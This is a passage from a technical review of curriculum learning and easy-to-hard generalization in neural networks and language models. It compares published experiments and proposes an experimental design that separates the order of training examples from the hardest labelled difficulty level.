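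The study's results held on Food-101, a larger collection of food photographs, and on a version of it with naturally noisy labels. On the original Food-101, curricula helped only under a short training budget. The study seems to conflict with Hacohen and Weinshall, who found gains under normal training, but the difference is probably due to the setting. Hacohen and Weinshall's clearest gains came from small networks and, in several cases, a few thousand images, whereas Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur used a large network and at least 45,000 images. The question is still open, since *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) found that an easy-to-hard order beat a fixed mixture with the same total exposure to each difficulty level.

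### The accuracy just before the hard data arrive

Nearly every arm in these studies trained on labelled data from the target distribution, and nearly every test measured accuracy across that whole distribution. But a curriculum with a clear switch has an easy-only phase before the switch, and testing the last checkpoint from that phase on hard examples would measure easy-only training with almost no extra work. The classical papers report very few such tests.

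| Study | Labelled data in the last stage | Test set | Result before the hard data arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, shapes | 10,000 target images | Target images | "Poor results" from easy shapes alone, with no number |
| Bengio and colleagues, words | Text using the full vocabulary | Text using the full vocabulary | A curve for all test words together, worse than the baseline |
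| Weinshall and colleagues | All training images | All test images | No separate score for hard images |
| Hacohen and Weinshall | All training images | All test images | No separate score for hard images |
| Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur | All training images in most schedules | All test images | No separate score for hard images |

The two entries for Bengio and colleagues are the most informative. In the shapes experiment, the curriculum with the longest easy phase worked best, but a network trained only on easy shapes did badly on general ones. In the word experiment, the curriculum model overtook the baseline only after about a billion updates, shortly after training expanded to the full vocabulary. Each time the vocabulary grew, the model quickly improved on the new words. It could hardly have ranked them well earlier, because it had never trained on them.

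Saglietti and colleagues did follow accuracy on hard examples through both phases, in their model of the perceptron experiment. The model gives a formula for accuracy at any difficulty:

$$A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{R}{\sqrt{T\,(Q_r + \Delta\,Q_i)}}\right)$$

Here $R$ measures how well the network's weights match the true rule, and $T$ is the size of the true rule's weights. $Q_r$ and $Q_i$ are the sizes of the network's weights on relevant and irrelevant inputs. $\Delta$ is how much the irrelevant inputs vary, which is 0 for easy examples and 1 for hard ones.

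If $T = Q_r = 1$ and $R = 0.8$, accuracy on easy examples is 79.5% for any $Q_i$. Accuracy on hard examples is also 79.5% if $Q_i = 0$, but falls to 69.1% if $Q_i = 1$. The irrelevant inputs are always zero in easy examples, so easy-only training never corrects the weights on those inputs. Its success here depends largely on whether those weights happened to start out small.

When Saglietti and colleagues started the network with large weights, the curriculum was ahead during the easy phase but fell behind both other orders once training moved to the hard examples. A measurement taken after only the easy examples can therefore give the opposite result from a final comparison in the same run.

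In *Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework*, Kommalage, Mohottala and colleagues (2026) sorted the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into five equal groups by difficulty, using a teacher network that had trained on all of them. They added one group every 20 epochs. A control arm added images at the same pace but in random order. They also divided the test images into fifths by difficulty and scored the model on each fifth after every stage.

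| Share of training images introduced | All test images, random order | All test images, curriculum | Hardest fifth, random order | Hardest fifth, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61.13% | 69.81% | 35.15% | 28.65% |
| 40% | 70.23% | 73.02% | 38.05% | 31.20% |
| 60% | 80.65% | 82.92% | 47.15% | 42.05% |
| 80% | 83.87% | 84.43% | 51.55% | 44.60% |
| 100% | 84.30% | 86.11% | 52.90% | 50.65% |

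The curriculum model was more accurate than the random-order model across all test images at every stage, and Kommalage and colleagues recommend the curriculum as a way to get more from limited data. On the hardest fifth of the images, however, it was less accurate at every stage. Its overall lead came from the easier images. After the first stage, it classified 98.15% of the easiest fifth correctly, compared with 88.55% for the random-order model.

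The 80% row is the closest to an easy-only measurement, because the curriculum model had trained on every group except the hardest by then. The curriculum model scored 7 percentage points below a model trained on an equally large random sample. Adding the hardest group raised its accuracy on the hardest test images by 6 points, while the random-order model gained only 1.35 points in the last stage. Most of the curriculum model's late improvement on hard images therefore seems to come from the hard labels rather than the additional training time.

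Whether this experiment shows a curriculum gain also depends on what the curriculum is compared with. For ResNet-18, one of the two networks tested, under one learning-rate schedule, the curriculum reached 86.13%. That was 1.69 points above the random order at the same pace (84.44%) and 3.07 points below standard training on all the data from the start (89.20%). None of the curricula tested beat standard training with tuned settings.

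The 80% checkpoint is still an imperfect test of easy-only training because a fifth of the run, 20 epochs, remained. A model that spent those epochs on the four easier groups might score somewhat higher on the hardest images. That extra run would also separate the effect of the hard labels from the effect of more training.

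## Why a curriculum gain does not predict performance without hard labels

The classical papers mostly omit the accuracy just before training on hard data begins. Inferring it from the curriculum gain they do report requires an extra assumption about how models learn. The best candidate is that curricula work because models reuse skills from easy problems.

### Five accuracies on one hard test

Suppose a researcher has the 1,100 labelled MATH problems from the earlier example, 500 easy and 600 hard, and a separate test set of only level 4 and 5 problems. The researcher trains five copies of the same pretrained model in different ways, then evaluates each on that test set.

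| Accuracy on the hard test | Training | Hard labels used |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot ($Z$) | None for this task | 0 |
| Easy-only ($E$) | 500 easy problems | 0 |
| Hard-trained ($H$) | 600 hard problems | 600 |
| Random order ($R$) | All 1,100 problems, shuffled | 600 |
| Curriculum ($C$) | The same 1,100 problems, easy ones first | 600 |

The curriculum gain is $C - R$. Easy-to-hard generalization is $E$, which is hard to interpret without comparing it with $Z$ and $H$. If $E$ is close to $Z$, the easy labels helped almost not at all, and if it is close to $H$, they helped almost as much as hard labels would have. The curriculum gain doesn't use $E$, $Z$, or $H$, the three numbers that matter for easy-only training.

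Here are two invented cases with the same gain:

| | $Z$ | $E$ | $H$ | $R$ | $C$ | Curriculum gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 20% | 22% | 60% | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| Case B | 20% | 58% | 60% | 60% | 65% | 5 points |

Of the 40 points that hard labels add, easy labels add 2 in case A and 38 in case B. The model in case A might never have learned a technique that most level 5 problems require and no easy problem uses. The model in case B might know the technique from pretraining and need the easy problems only to learn to work carefully and put its final answer in the right place. Starting with easy problems makes training slightly more effective for both models.

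The subtraction hides the difference because both arms received the same 600 hard labels. Adding those labels to the easy ones raises the score by 38 points in case A and 2 points in case B, but both $C$ and $R$ include that increase, so it cancels.

A gain of zero would be just as uninformative. If $C$ were 60% in both cases, $E$ could still be 22% or 58%. The relationship might even be negative, since a model that can solve hard problems after training only on easy ones has less to gain from a well-chosen order. Hase and colleagues suggest that strong easy-to-hard generalization could reduce the need for heavily engineered curricula.

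### One best solution

The clearest case is a convex training problem, where the error plotted against the model's weights forms a bowl. If the bowl has a single lowest point, training with a suitable step size reaches it from any starting point. Let $L_{\text{easy}}(w)$ be the total error on the easy examples for a model with weights $w$, and $L_{\text{hard}}(w)$ the total error on the hard ones.

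- Random order minimizes $L_{\text{easy}} + L_{\text{hard}}$ throughout.
- A curriculum minimizes $L_{\text{easy}}$, then $L_{\text{easy}} + L_{\text{hard}}$.
- Easy-only training minimizes $L_{\text{easy}}$ and stops.

A curriculum and random order end up minimizing the same loss function, so after enough training they reach the same weights and $C = R$. Only their speed can differ. Dropping the hard data changes the loss function, and its minimum may then be at different weights.

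Weinshall and colleagues worked out the difference in speed for linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. They defined an example's difficulty, $\Psi$, as the distance between its label and the prediction of the best possible model. The expected progress in one training step, measured as the fall in the squared distance to the best weights, is

$$\Delta(\Psi) = 4\eta\,\mathbb{E}[r^2\lambda^2\cos^2\vartheta] - 4\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}[r^4\lambda^2\cos^2\vartheta] - 4\eta^2\,\Psi^2\,\mathbb{E}[r^2]$$

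where $\eta$ is the step size, $\lambda$ is the current distance to the best weights, $r$ is the length of the input, and $\vartheta$ is the angle between the input and the direction of the best weights. Difficulty appears only in the last term, which always reduces progress. Easier examples therefore bring the model to the best weights faster.

This definition of difficulty also differs from the one that matters for easy-only training, which is how hard a problem is for people to label. If the best model fits a problem's correct label exactly, then $\Psi = 0$ and the problem counts as perfectly easy in this theory, even if no human labeller could have supplied that label.

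In a convex problem, the easy stage has a lasting effect only if the training method is designed to preserve it. Saglietti and colleagues added a penalty that pulls the weights in the hard stage towards the solution from the easy stage. With this penalty, a curriculum improved final accuracy even when each stage trained until it stopped improving.

Training a deep network is a non-convex problem, so a curriculum can lead to a different solution, which is the idea behind treating a curriculum as a continuation method. Hacohen and Weinshall show that an ideal curriculum widens the gap between the best weights and alternatives that behave very differently, which makes the best weights easier to find. These accounts explain how $C$ can exceed $R$, but they concern the search for a good solution to the full problem, including its hard labels, so they do not determine $E$.

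### A linear example

Suppose the correct answer to every problem is $y = x_1 + 2x_2$, and $x_2 = 0$ in every easy problem. The model predicts $\hat{y} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and both weights start at zero.

Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the prediction error times that weight's input. Since $x_2$ is zero in every easy problem, easy-only training never changes $w_2$. It raises $w_1$ to 1, and the model then gets every easy problem right. For the hard input $(1, 1)$, the model predicts 1, but the answer is 3.

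More easy data would not help, and neither would testing on held-out easy problems, because $y = x_1 - 5x_2$ fits the easy labels just as well as the true rule does. $L_{\text{easy}}$ has a line of lowest points, one for each value of $w_2$, and training stops at the one nearest its start.

One labelled hard example, $(1, 1)$ with the answer 3, shows the error. Training on it and the easy example $(1, 0)$ leads to the unique solution $w = (1, 2)$ in either order, so the curriculum gain is zero. The curriculum doesn't save time here either. If every step uses both examples, with a step size of 0.1 on the total squared error, a model that starts from zero weights gets within 0.01 of the hard answer after 46 steps. A model that has finished easy training starts from $(1, 0)$ and needs 51 more steps.

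Real networks have a similar problem when an input is constant in the training data. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023), Abbe, Bengio and colleagues studied inputs that are each +1 or −1, and fixed one input at +1 during training. In the linear example, fixing $x_2$ at 1 turns the rule into $y = x_1 + 2$, which a network could fit through $w_2$ or by learning a constant 2. Abbe et al. proved that in some simple linear networks with small starting weights, the constant accounts for almost all of the effect. When $x_2$ is −1 at test time, such a network still predicts about $x_1 + 2$, which is about 4 too high.

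Now suppose pretraining has set $w_2$ to 2 and left $w_1$ at 0. The zero-shot prediction for $(1, 1)$ is 2, which is wrong. Easy-only training raises $w_1$ to 1 and leaves $w_2$ alone, so the prediction becomes 3, which is correct. The easy data and training procedure are the same as before, and only the starting point has changed.

The easy labels could not teach the model anything about $x_2$, but they could make a model that already had the right $w_2$ useful on hard problems, which is elicitation rather than teaching. Elicitation is clearer in a model that predicts $\hat{y} = s\,(x_1 + 2x_2)$, where pretraining has fixed the expression in brackets and the scale $s$ starts at zero. A single easy example, $(1, 0)$ with the answer 1, sets $s$ to 1, and every hard answer is then correct. A probe trained on a language model's internal activity works roughly like this. Hase and colleagues propose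 a similar explanation for their results, that easy data bring out knowledge and skills from pretraining regardless of how hard the problem is.

The model that starts with $w_2 = 0$ resembles case A, and the one that starts with $w_2 = 2$ resembles case B. After training, the two models are equally good on easy problems, so a researcher cannot tell from easy data which one they have.

### The argument from skill reuse

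Many real tasks involve skills that build on one another, which the linear example lacks. A defender of the inference could argue that a curriculum helps because the model learns a skill on easy problems and then applies it to hard ones. Easy-only training needs the same transfer, so on this view a large curriculum gain should at least raise a reader's estimate of $E$.

The argument has some force, but only if the gain comes from reuse. Some of the gains in the classical experiments came from avoiding mislabelled images, and in reinforcement learning, curricula can help simply by making rewards more frequent. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that must choose a number close to a target and gets almost no reward unless it lands nearby. In the simplest version, the paper's formula implies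 that an agent starting five target-widths away takes roughly 700 times as long to get within a tenth of a width as one starting three widths away. If the reward instead rises smoothly as the agent gets closer, the agent that starts farther away takes only about 15% longer.

They also found that, when actions cost effort, an agent without a curriculum may settle for doing almost nothing. A curriculum can prevent this by making success common early. However, their model uses the same target rule at every difficulty, so it assumes that what the agent learns on easy versions applies to hard ones and cannot be evidence that it does.

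#### Parity functions

Theoretical work on parity functions gives much better evidence of reuse. The input is a string of bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a few of them. The network has to learn which bits matter. If the bits are random, no single bit is correlated with the answer, so the network gets no signal from finding only some of the right ones.

*A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) starts training on easy inputs, in which nearly all the bits are +1. On these inputs, a −1 in a relevant bit usually changes the answer from its most common value, and a −1 elsewhere has no effect. In the paper's experiment, 20 of 100 bits were relevant and each bit was +1 with probability 39/40. The covariance between a relevant bit and the answer is then $0.95^{19} - 0.95^{21} \approx 0.037$, compared with zero for an irrelevant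 bit, and this difference is large enough for a network to find the relevant bits.

After this easy stage, training switched to labelled random inputs, and the network learned the function in 16,000 epochs in total. A network trained only on random inputs had learned nothing useful after 25,000. But the first network's error on random inputs stayed at 1/2, or chance, throughout the easy stage, and fell to zero soon after training on labelled random inputs began. In this experiment $Z$, $E$ and $H$ are all at chance, and $C$ is 100%.

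The network did reuse what it had learned about which bits matter, and this made the second stage possible. But it had not learned how to use those bits when many of them are −1. An easy input has two or three negative bits on average and a random one has about 50, so the easy labels gave almost no information about typical hard inputs.

Cornacchia and Mossel did not measure $R$, since their baseline never trained on the easy inputs. Two related studies compare training orders on the same labelled data. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, proved that a curriculum can need fewer training steps than random order when easy inputs are a tiny fraction of the dataset. In their experiments with five relevant bits out of 100, the curriculum saved the most labelled examples when 1% of the inputs were easy. When half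 were easy, the curriculum was slower than random order.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues tested both regimes. On a 30-bit parity, a network learned from a curriculum that gradually increased the number of negative bits, but failed when it saw examples in random order, even with 100,000 of them. On a 15-bit parity, they withheld the inputs with the most negative bits. The network then learned simpler functions that fit the training data but not the withheld inputs, and the fewer negative bits the training inputs had, the less of the true function it learned.

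In their simplest case, the answer is $x_1x_2$ and the training data never contain two negatives. The function $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ gives the right answer on the three remaining inputs: 1 for $(1, 1)$, and −1 for both $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. For $(-1, -1)$ it gives −3, but the answer is 1. A small transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) learned almost exactly this function.

The same preference for simple functions helps in a curriculum, because the network finds a few relevant bits at a time and the next batch of labels corrects the rest. Easy-only training has no later batch of labels to make these corrections.

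In some cases, no learner could solve the hard problems from easy labels alone. Cornacchia and Mossel define a function called a Hamming mixture, which follows one parity when an input has few positive bits and a completely different one when it has more. If all the easy inputs fall on one side of the cutoff, their labels are identical to those of an ordinary parity. Learning the easy data perfectly would then give no information about the hard labels.

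#### Composed skills

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which the reuse is clear, even to defenders of the argument who might object that finding the relevant bits is hardly a skill. The task is an abstract version of questions that combine facts in the prompt with facts the model already knows. If the prompt says that John plays quarterback and the football game is on Sunday, a model needs to know that quarterbacks play football to work out when John plays. The task chains $k$ such steps, each combining a link from the prompt with a hidden link that the network must learn.

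For $k = 16$, their transformer has five layers. The first learns to take one step, and the second joins two single steps into a two-step result. Each later layer joins two results from the layer before, doubling the length to 4, 8 and 16. The curriculum has one stage for each length.

A network whose training stops after the 8-step stage cannot answer 16-step questions. The proof shows that a layer receives no training signal before its own stage, so the fifth layer is still at its starting value of zero. By then the network has learned every hidden link, which is all the information the 16-step task requires. It lacks only the ability to join two 8-step results, which it would learn from the first 16-step labels.

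The order of the examples matters little. Wang, Nichani and colleagues proved that training on all the lengths at once also succeeds, with the same bound on the number of examples as the curriculum. Training on 16-step examples alone is much harder, since the resources required grow exponentially with the number of steps. Reuse is therefore essential in this task even though the theory does not guarantee a curriculum gain, and $E$ is still poor. *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?* (2024) models the same idea for reinforcement learning, with an agent that masters each basic skill before training on a task that combines them. The agent learns faster and is more robust to noise, but these benefits also depend on a final stage of training on the combined task.

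Even if a researcher could trace a curriculum gain to reuse, it would show only that the easy stage left the model with something that made the hard labels more useful, not that the model could do without them. To solve hard problems without hard labels, the model must already have every skill they require, from the easy data or from pretraining, and must combine those skills correctly without a labelled example of the combination. The parity network had identified the right bits but had not learned the rule for using them. The transformer had every link but could not join them over the full length.

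#### Evidence from language models

Language models have an advantage over the network in this theory because they can write down intermediate results and apply the same skill repeatedly. The outcome seems to depend on whether the easy problems already involve combining skills.

Training on separate skills has usually transferred poorly to problems that combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of maths skills, one skill at a time. The models often got more than 69% of the single-skill problems right, but almost always failed on problems that required both. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) compared two kinds of training data with the same starting model and budget. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on unfamiliar chains of functions by 10.0 points, to 14.8%, while training on chains raised it by 37.8 points,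 to 42.6%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports the same pattern, and that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

Training on short combinations transfers much better to longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second required the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. Accuracy rose from 46% to 74% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found a similar effect in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, their models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had seen in training and used new solution structures, although they remained weak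 on some lopsided ones.

These two results are the best support for the skill-reuse argument. Both come from testing models on longer problems than they trained on, which measures easy-to-hard generalization directly, and neither relies on a curriculum gain.

*Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on worked examples and then used reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts, so the models had hard supervision. Models whose worked examples included a few two-part problems improved substantially. Those that had learned only the separate skills did not improve at all, even with rewards for correct answers to the hard problems. This conflicts with an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had. *Select and Improve* does not resolve the disagreement.

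## Designing a test that separates example order from the hardest labelled level

A gain from a curriculum does not show how accurate a model would be if trained without hard labels. To measure both, an experiment has to vary the order of the examples and the hardest labelled level separately. Few published experiments do this. The design is simple, and with MATH's five levels it needs only seven trained models and one untrained one.

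### The order-by-level design

1. Choose a difficulty scale and rank every problem on it before any training.
2. Pick two values for the hardest labelled level, such as 3 and 5.
3. At each value, train in three orders: random, easy first and hard first.
4. Give every arm the same number of labelled problems and the same number of updates (the steps that change the model's weights).
5. Add two comparators: the zero-shot baseline, and a hard-trained model that learns only from levels 4 and 5.
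6. Score every model separately at each test level, including levels well above the hardest labelled one.

In the table below, the letters stand for the five accuracies on hard problems from the invented cases.

| Labelled problems | Random order | Easy first | Hard first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $Z$ | – | – |
| 500 from levels 1–3 | $E$ | Truncated curriculum | Reverse order, easy-only |
| 500 from levels 1–5 | $R$ | $C$ | Reverse order |
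| 500 from levels 4–5 | $H$ | – | – |

Comparing arms within a row isolates the effect of order, and comparing within a column isolates the effect of the labels. The curriculum gain is the difference $C - R$ in the third row. The same subtraction in the second row gives the effect of order in easy-only training, which is not a curriculum gain because neither arm receives hard labels.

Because the total is fixed at 500 problems, the third row swaps easy labels for hard ones instead of adding hard labels to the easy set. In MATH's proportions, 500 problems from all five levels include only about 227 easy ones. A researcher who wants to measure the effect of adding 600 hard labels should include an arm with all 1,100 problems, and another with a random sample of 500 from them to separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of more data.

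The arms also need the same number of updates, because an arm that trains on easy problems and then on hard ones can end up with twice the training of an arm that sees only one set. They need a similar number of tuning attempts too, a precaution Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur took in their image experiments.

Testing at several levels above the hardest labelled one matters because transfer may be good one level up and absent five levels up. If the hardest labelled level is 3, MATH has only two harder levels, 4 and 5. A program that generates problems can produce as many harder levels as the researcher wants.

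### Training on 1 to 5 steps and testing on 6 to 18

In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) ran the easy-only row of this design and the zero-shot baseline on generated problems. In the main type, people own, give away and compare quantities. For example, Joshua has 15 metres of rope, receives 14 more, and then has 5 more than Alex. Finding that Alex has 24 metres takes two steps, so the difficulty is 2. The models trained on 4,096 labelled problems at each level from 1 to 5 and were tested on 128 new problems at each level from 1 to 18.

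They compared random order with two schedules that put easy problems first and two that put hard problems first. All five schedules used 49,152 training examples, which came to 192 updates in the reinforcement-learning runs. Those runs used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

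The results for Llama 3.2 1B, the smaller of their two Llama models, were as follows.

| Steps in test problem | Zero-shot | Random order | Easy first | Points from easy training | Points from order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 90% | 91% | 51 | 1 |
| 6 | 16% | 87% | 86% | 71 | −1 |
| 8 | 18% | 71% | 73% | 53 | 2 |
| 10 | 5% | 60% | 63% | 55 | 3 |
| 11 or more | 3% | 27% | 28% | 24 | 1 |

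The last row covers eight levels, or 1,024 test problems. At these accuracies, the sampling error of a difference between two trained arms is about 2 points. The 1-point effect of order is within that error, and the 24-point effect of easy training is far outside it. The other three schedules and a second reinforcement-learning method gave similar results.

The same pattern holds for all four models with accuracy reported by level. On problems with 11 or more steps, easy training added between 6 and 43 points, and example order added between 0 and 2. Qwen3-1.7B gained the least, but it had less room to improve because it solved 69% of these problems before training.

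Transfer also depends on what the harder problems require. In a second type of problem, every quantity is given and the answer is their total, so a model can succeed by adding up all the numbers in the text. After training on problems with 10 or fewer quantities, Llama 3.2 3B rose from 10% to 87% on problems with 16 or more, but these longer problems need no new method.

#### What the order effect includes

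The schedules changed the mix of difficulty levels as well as their order. In the easy-first schedule shown in the table, each phase uses a single level and the last phase runs twice as long, so a third of all training examples come from level 5, compared with a fifth under random order. The other easy-first schedule adds one level at a time to a growing pool, which gives level 1 about 41% of the examples and level 5 about 7%. Since accuracy was similar under all of these mixtures, the finding that order matters little is probably safe. If accuracy had differed, it would have been unclear whether the order or the mixture was responsible. A stricter test would train every arm on each problem the same number of times.

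Mordig and colleagues found that ordering the easy problems did not help the models extrapolate, and they present this as a limit of curriculum learning. But all five schedules stop at 5 steps, so they all count as easy-only training on the test of 6 to 18 steps. The experiment leaves open whether a curriculum that went on to labelled problems of 18 steps would beat random order over the same range. Mordig and colleagues also note that a curriculum might speed up training without changing the final accuracy, which a fixed number of updates cannot reveal.

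#### The missing hard-trained arm

No model in the study trained on problems of 6 to 18 steps, so there is no $H$ to compare with. This matters little for Llama 3.2 3B, whose accuracy at 11 or more steps rose from 44% to 87%, because hard labels could have added at most another 13 points. For Llama 3.2 1B, at 27%, they could have added anything from nothing to 73 points. Its training may have achieved nearly everything that hard labels could, or only a modest part of it, and only an arm trained on the hard range could show which.

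#### When supervised fine-tuning hurts

Mordig and colleagues also trained models to imitate written solutions. On the addition problems and a set of logic puzzles, this sometimes left accuracy on the harder levels below the zero-shot baseline. They suspect that the models memorized the structure of the training problems, whereas reinforcement learning made them search for solutions.

The comparison between the two methods is confounded because the supervised runs updated only a small set of added weights (LoRA), while the reinforcement-learning runs updated the whole model, and the learning rates differed by a factor of 100 or more. Still, whatever the cause, performance in those runs did drop below zero-shot, and without a zero-shot arm the result would have looked like weak but positive transfer.

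### Adding the arms that train on hard tasks

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, come closest to the full design. They used GRPO to train language models to act in five environments: an online shop (WebShop), a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), a simulated household (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). They classified each task as easy or hard by how well the base version of Qwen2.5-7B did on it over eight attempts. The success rates below are for the smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the hard test tasks.

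| Environment | Zero-shot | Easy-only | Hard-trained | Both, mixed | Easy, then hard | Hard, then easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 10.6 | 75.3 | 84.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 82.4 |
| SearchQA | 6.5 | 16.9 | 19.4 | 22.1 | 19.8 | 18.7 |
| TextCraft | 2.3 | 49.4 | 42.2 | 47.4 | 52.9 | 40.1 |
| ALFWorld | 8.0 | 82.0 | 92.9 | 89.8 | 93.4 | 92.3 |
| BabyAI | 48.0 | 79.0 | 77.3 | 77.5 | 82.2 | 80.4 |
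| Average | 15.1 | 60.5 | 63.3 | 64.2 | 66.7 | 62.8 |

On average, training on easy tasks added about 45 points, training on hard tasks instead added another 3, and putting easy tasks before hard ones added 2.5 over mixing them. But hard-trained models were ahead of easy-trained ones by 11 points in ALFWorld and behind by 7 in TextCraft.

The order effect looks less dependable in the larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, where the easy-first arm trailed the mixture by 4.4 points on hard WebShop tasks and 1.1 points on hard SearchQA tasks. The 7B mixture's ALFWorld scores are unreliable, because the overall average of 92.0% is lower than both the easy-task score (97.7%) and the hard-task score (97.2%), which is impossible.

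The experiment has two difficulty levels, so it measures transfer across only one, fairly small gap in difficulty. An agent that learns to use the shop's search box on easy purchases can also use it on hard ones. Much of the 45-point gain may come from learning the environment, which easy and hard tasks share.

### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

The number of steps in a generated problem is a clean measure of difficulty, but most real datasets have no comparable measure. Kordi and colleagues ranked problems using the published results of 4,354 to 5,870 language models per dataset.

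They fitted these results with item response theory, which testing organizations use to calibrate exam questions. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each model $j$ an ability $\theta_j$ and each question $i$ a difficulty $\beta_i$. The probability of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance falls to 12% if the question is 2 units harder and rises to 88% if it is 2 units easier. The fitting procedure finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain the whole table of right and wrong answers. Kordi and colleagues also tried versions with extra parameters, such as one for lucky guesses, but these gave odd results. One version placed questions that no model had answered correctly near the middle of the scale. The simple version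 was very stable, with a random quarter of the models producing almost the same ranking as all of them.

They then fine-tuned a model on each of their ten equal difficulty bins in turn, and transfer varied by dataset. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, models trained on the easiest bin did well on nearby bins and much worse from the middle bins upwards. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins made models worse at easy questions. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training on any bin changed almost nothing. The results were broadly similar for seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, with some exceptions. On GSM8K, for instance, Qwen models transferred moderately well and Llama models mostly did not.

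They measured the weak agreement between their scale and human ratings with rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The highest values were 0.56, for answer length in MATH, and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K. In MATH, the number of steps had a correlation of −0.08. A third-grade question that asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving was in the hardest bin, and Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both got it wrong. A college-level question about classifying an enzyme was in the easiest bin.

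Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) found much better agreement in *Easy2Hard-Bench*. They also ranked problems by applying item response theory to the results of thousands of models, then asked 50 people which problem in each of a set of pairs was harder. The model-based ranking matched the majority's choice for 94% of pairs in GSM8K, 74% in ARC and 73% in Winogrande, a test of common sense. Guessing would give 50%.

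Two differences probably explain most of the contradiction. Ding and colleagues asked people to judge the problems directly, whereas Kordi and colleagues relied largely on stand-ins for human judgement, such as school grade and question length. These can misjudge difficulty, since a third-grade question can be confusing and a long question can be simple. Kordi and colleagues also say that Ding's team searched for a subset of models whose rankings best matched human judgement, which would raise the agreement by construction. Even so, many participants found it hard to rank pairs from ARC and Winogrande, so human difficulty may not be well defined on those datasets.

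Measuring difficulty by a model's success rate requires knowing the correct answers, so researchers can do it on a benchmark but not on problems that nobody can label. Human ratings do not have this limitation, because a person can often tell that a problem is beyond them without solving it. An experiment that uses a human scale can also report the model-based difficulty of each level.

The range of the scale matters as much as its source. Kordi and colleagues' MATH data contain only level 5 problems, so even their easiest bin is hard by the dataset's own ratings. For a model trained only on that bin, the hardest labelled level is 1 out of 10 by bin and 5 out of 5 by MATH's ratings.

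### Which level to label when labels are scarce

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, asked which tenth of a dataset gives the best results with GRPO if a developer can afford to label only that much. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the untrained model solved it, with five attempts per problem on GSM8K. They then trained on the hardest 10%, the easiest 10%, 10% around the middle or a random 10%, with the same number of updates for each. These are the gains in GSM8K test accuracy, in percentage points.

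| Model | Easiest 10% | Middle 10% | Random 10% | Hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

The hardest problems gave the best result in every row. For the first three models, their margin was 22 to 31 points over the easiest problems but only 1 to 5 points over a random tenth. These figures are stronger evidence for avoiding the easiest problems than for seeking out the hardest.

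The explanation lies in how GRPO learns. It compares several answers to the same problem, so if all of them are right or all of them are wrong, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ and writes four answers, the chance of getting a mixture of right and wrong ones is

$$1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4$$

The chance of a mixed group is 87.5% when $p$ is 50%, and about 4% when $p$ is 1% or 99%. In Pikus and colleagues' runs, Qwen3-4B produced mixed groups in 34% of its training steps on the hardest problems and in 4% on the easiest. Llama 3.1 8B started with much lower accuracy on GSM8K, so even its easiest problems gave mixed groups 21% of the time, and the choice of problems mattered far less.

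The symmetry of the formula implies that problems can also be too hard, and two studies found signs of this. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) trained models on problems that they initially solved less than 5% of the time. Learning slowed sharply, and accuracy on the test problems first rose and then collapsed. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on either MATH levels 1 to 3 or all five levels. Training on the easy levels alone worked as well or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29.0% of level 4 test problems after easy-only training and 24.9% after full training. On level 5 the figures were 14.9% and 12.5%.

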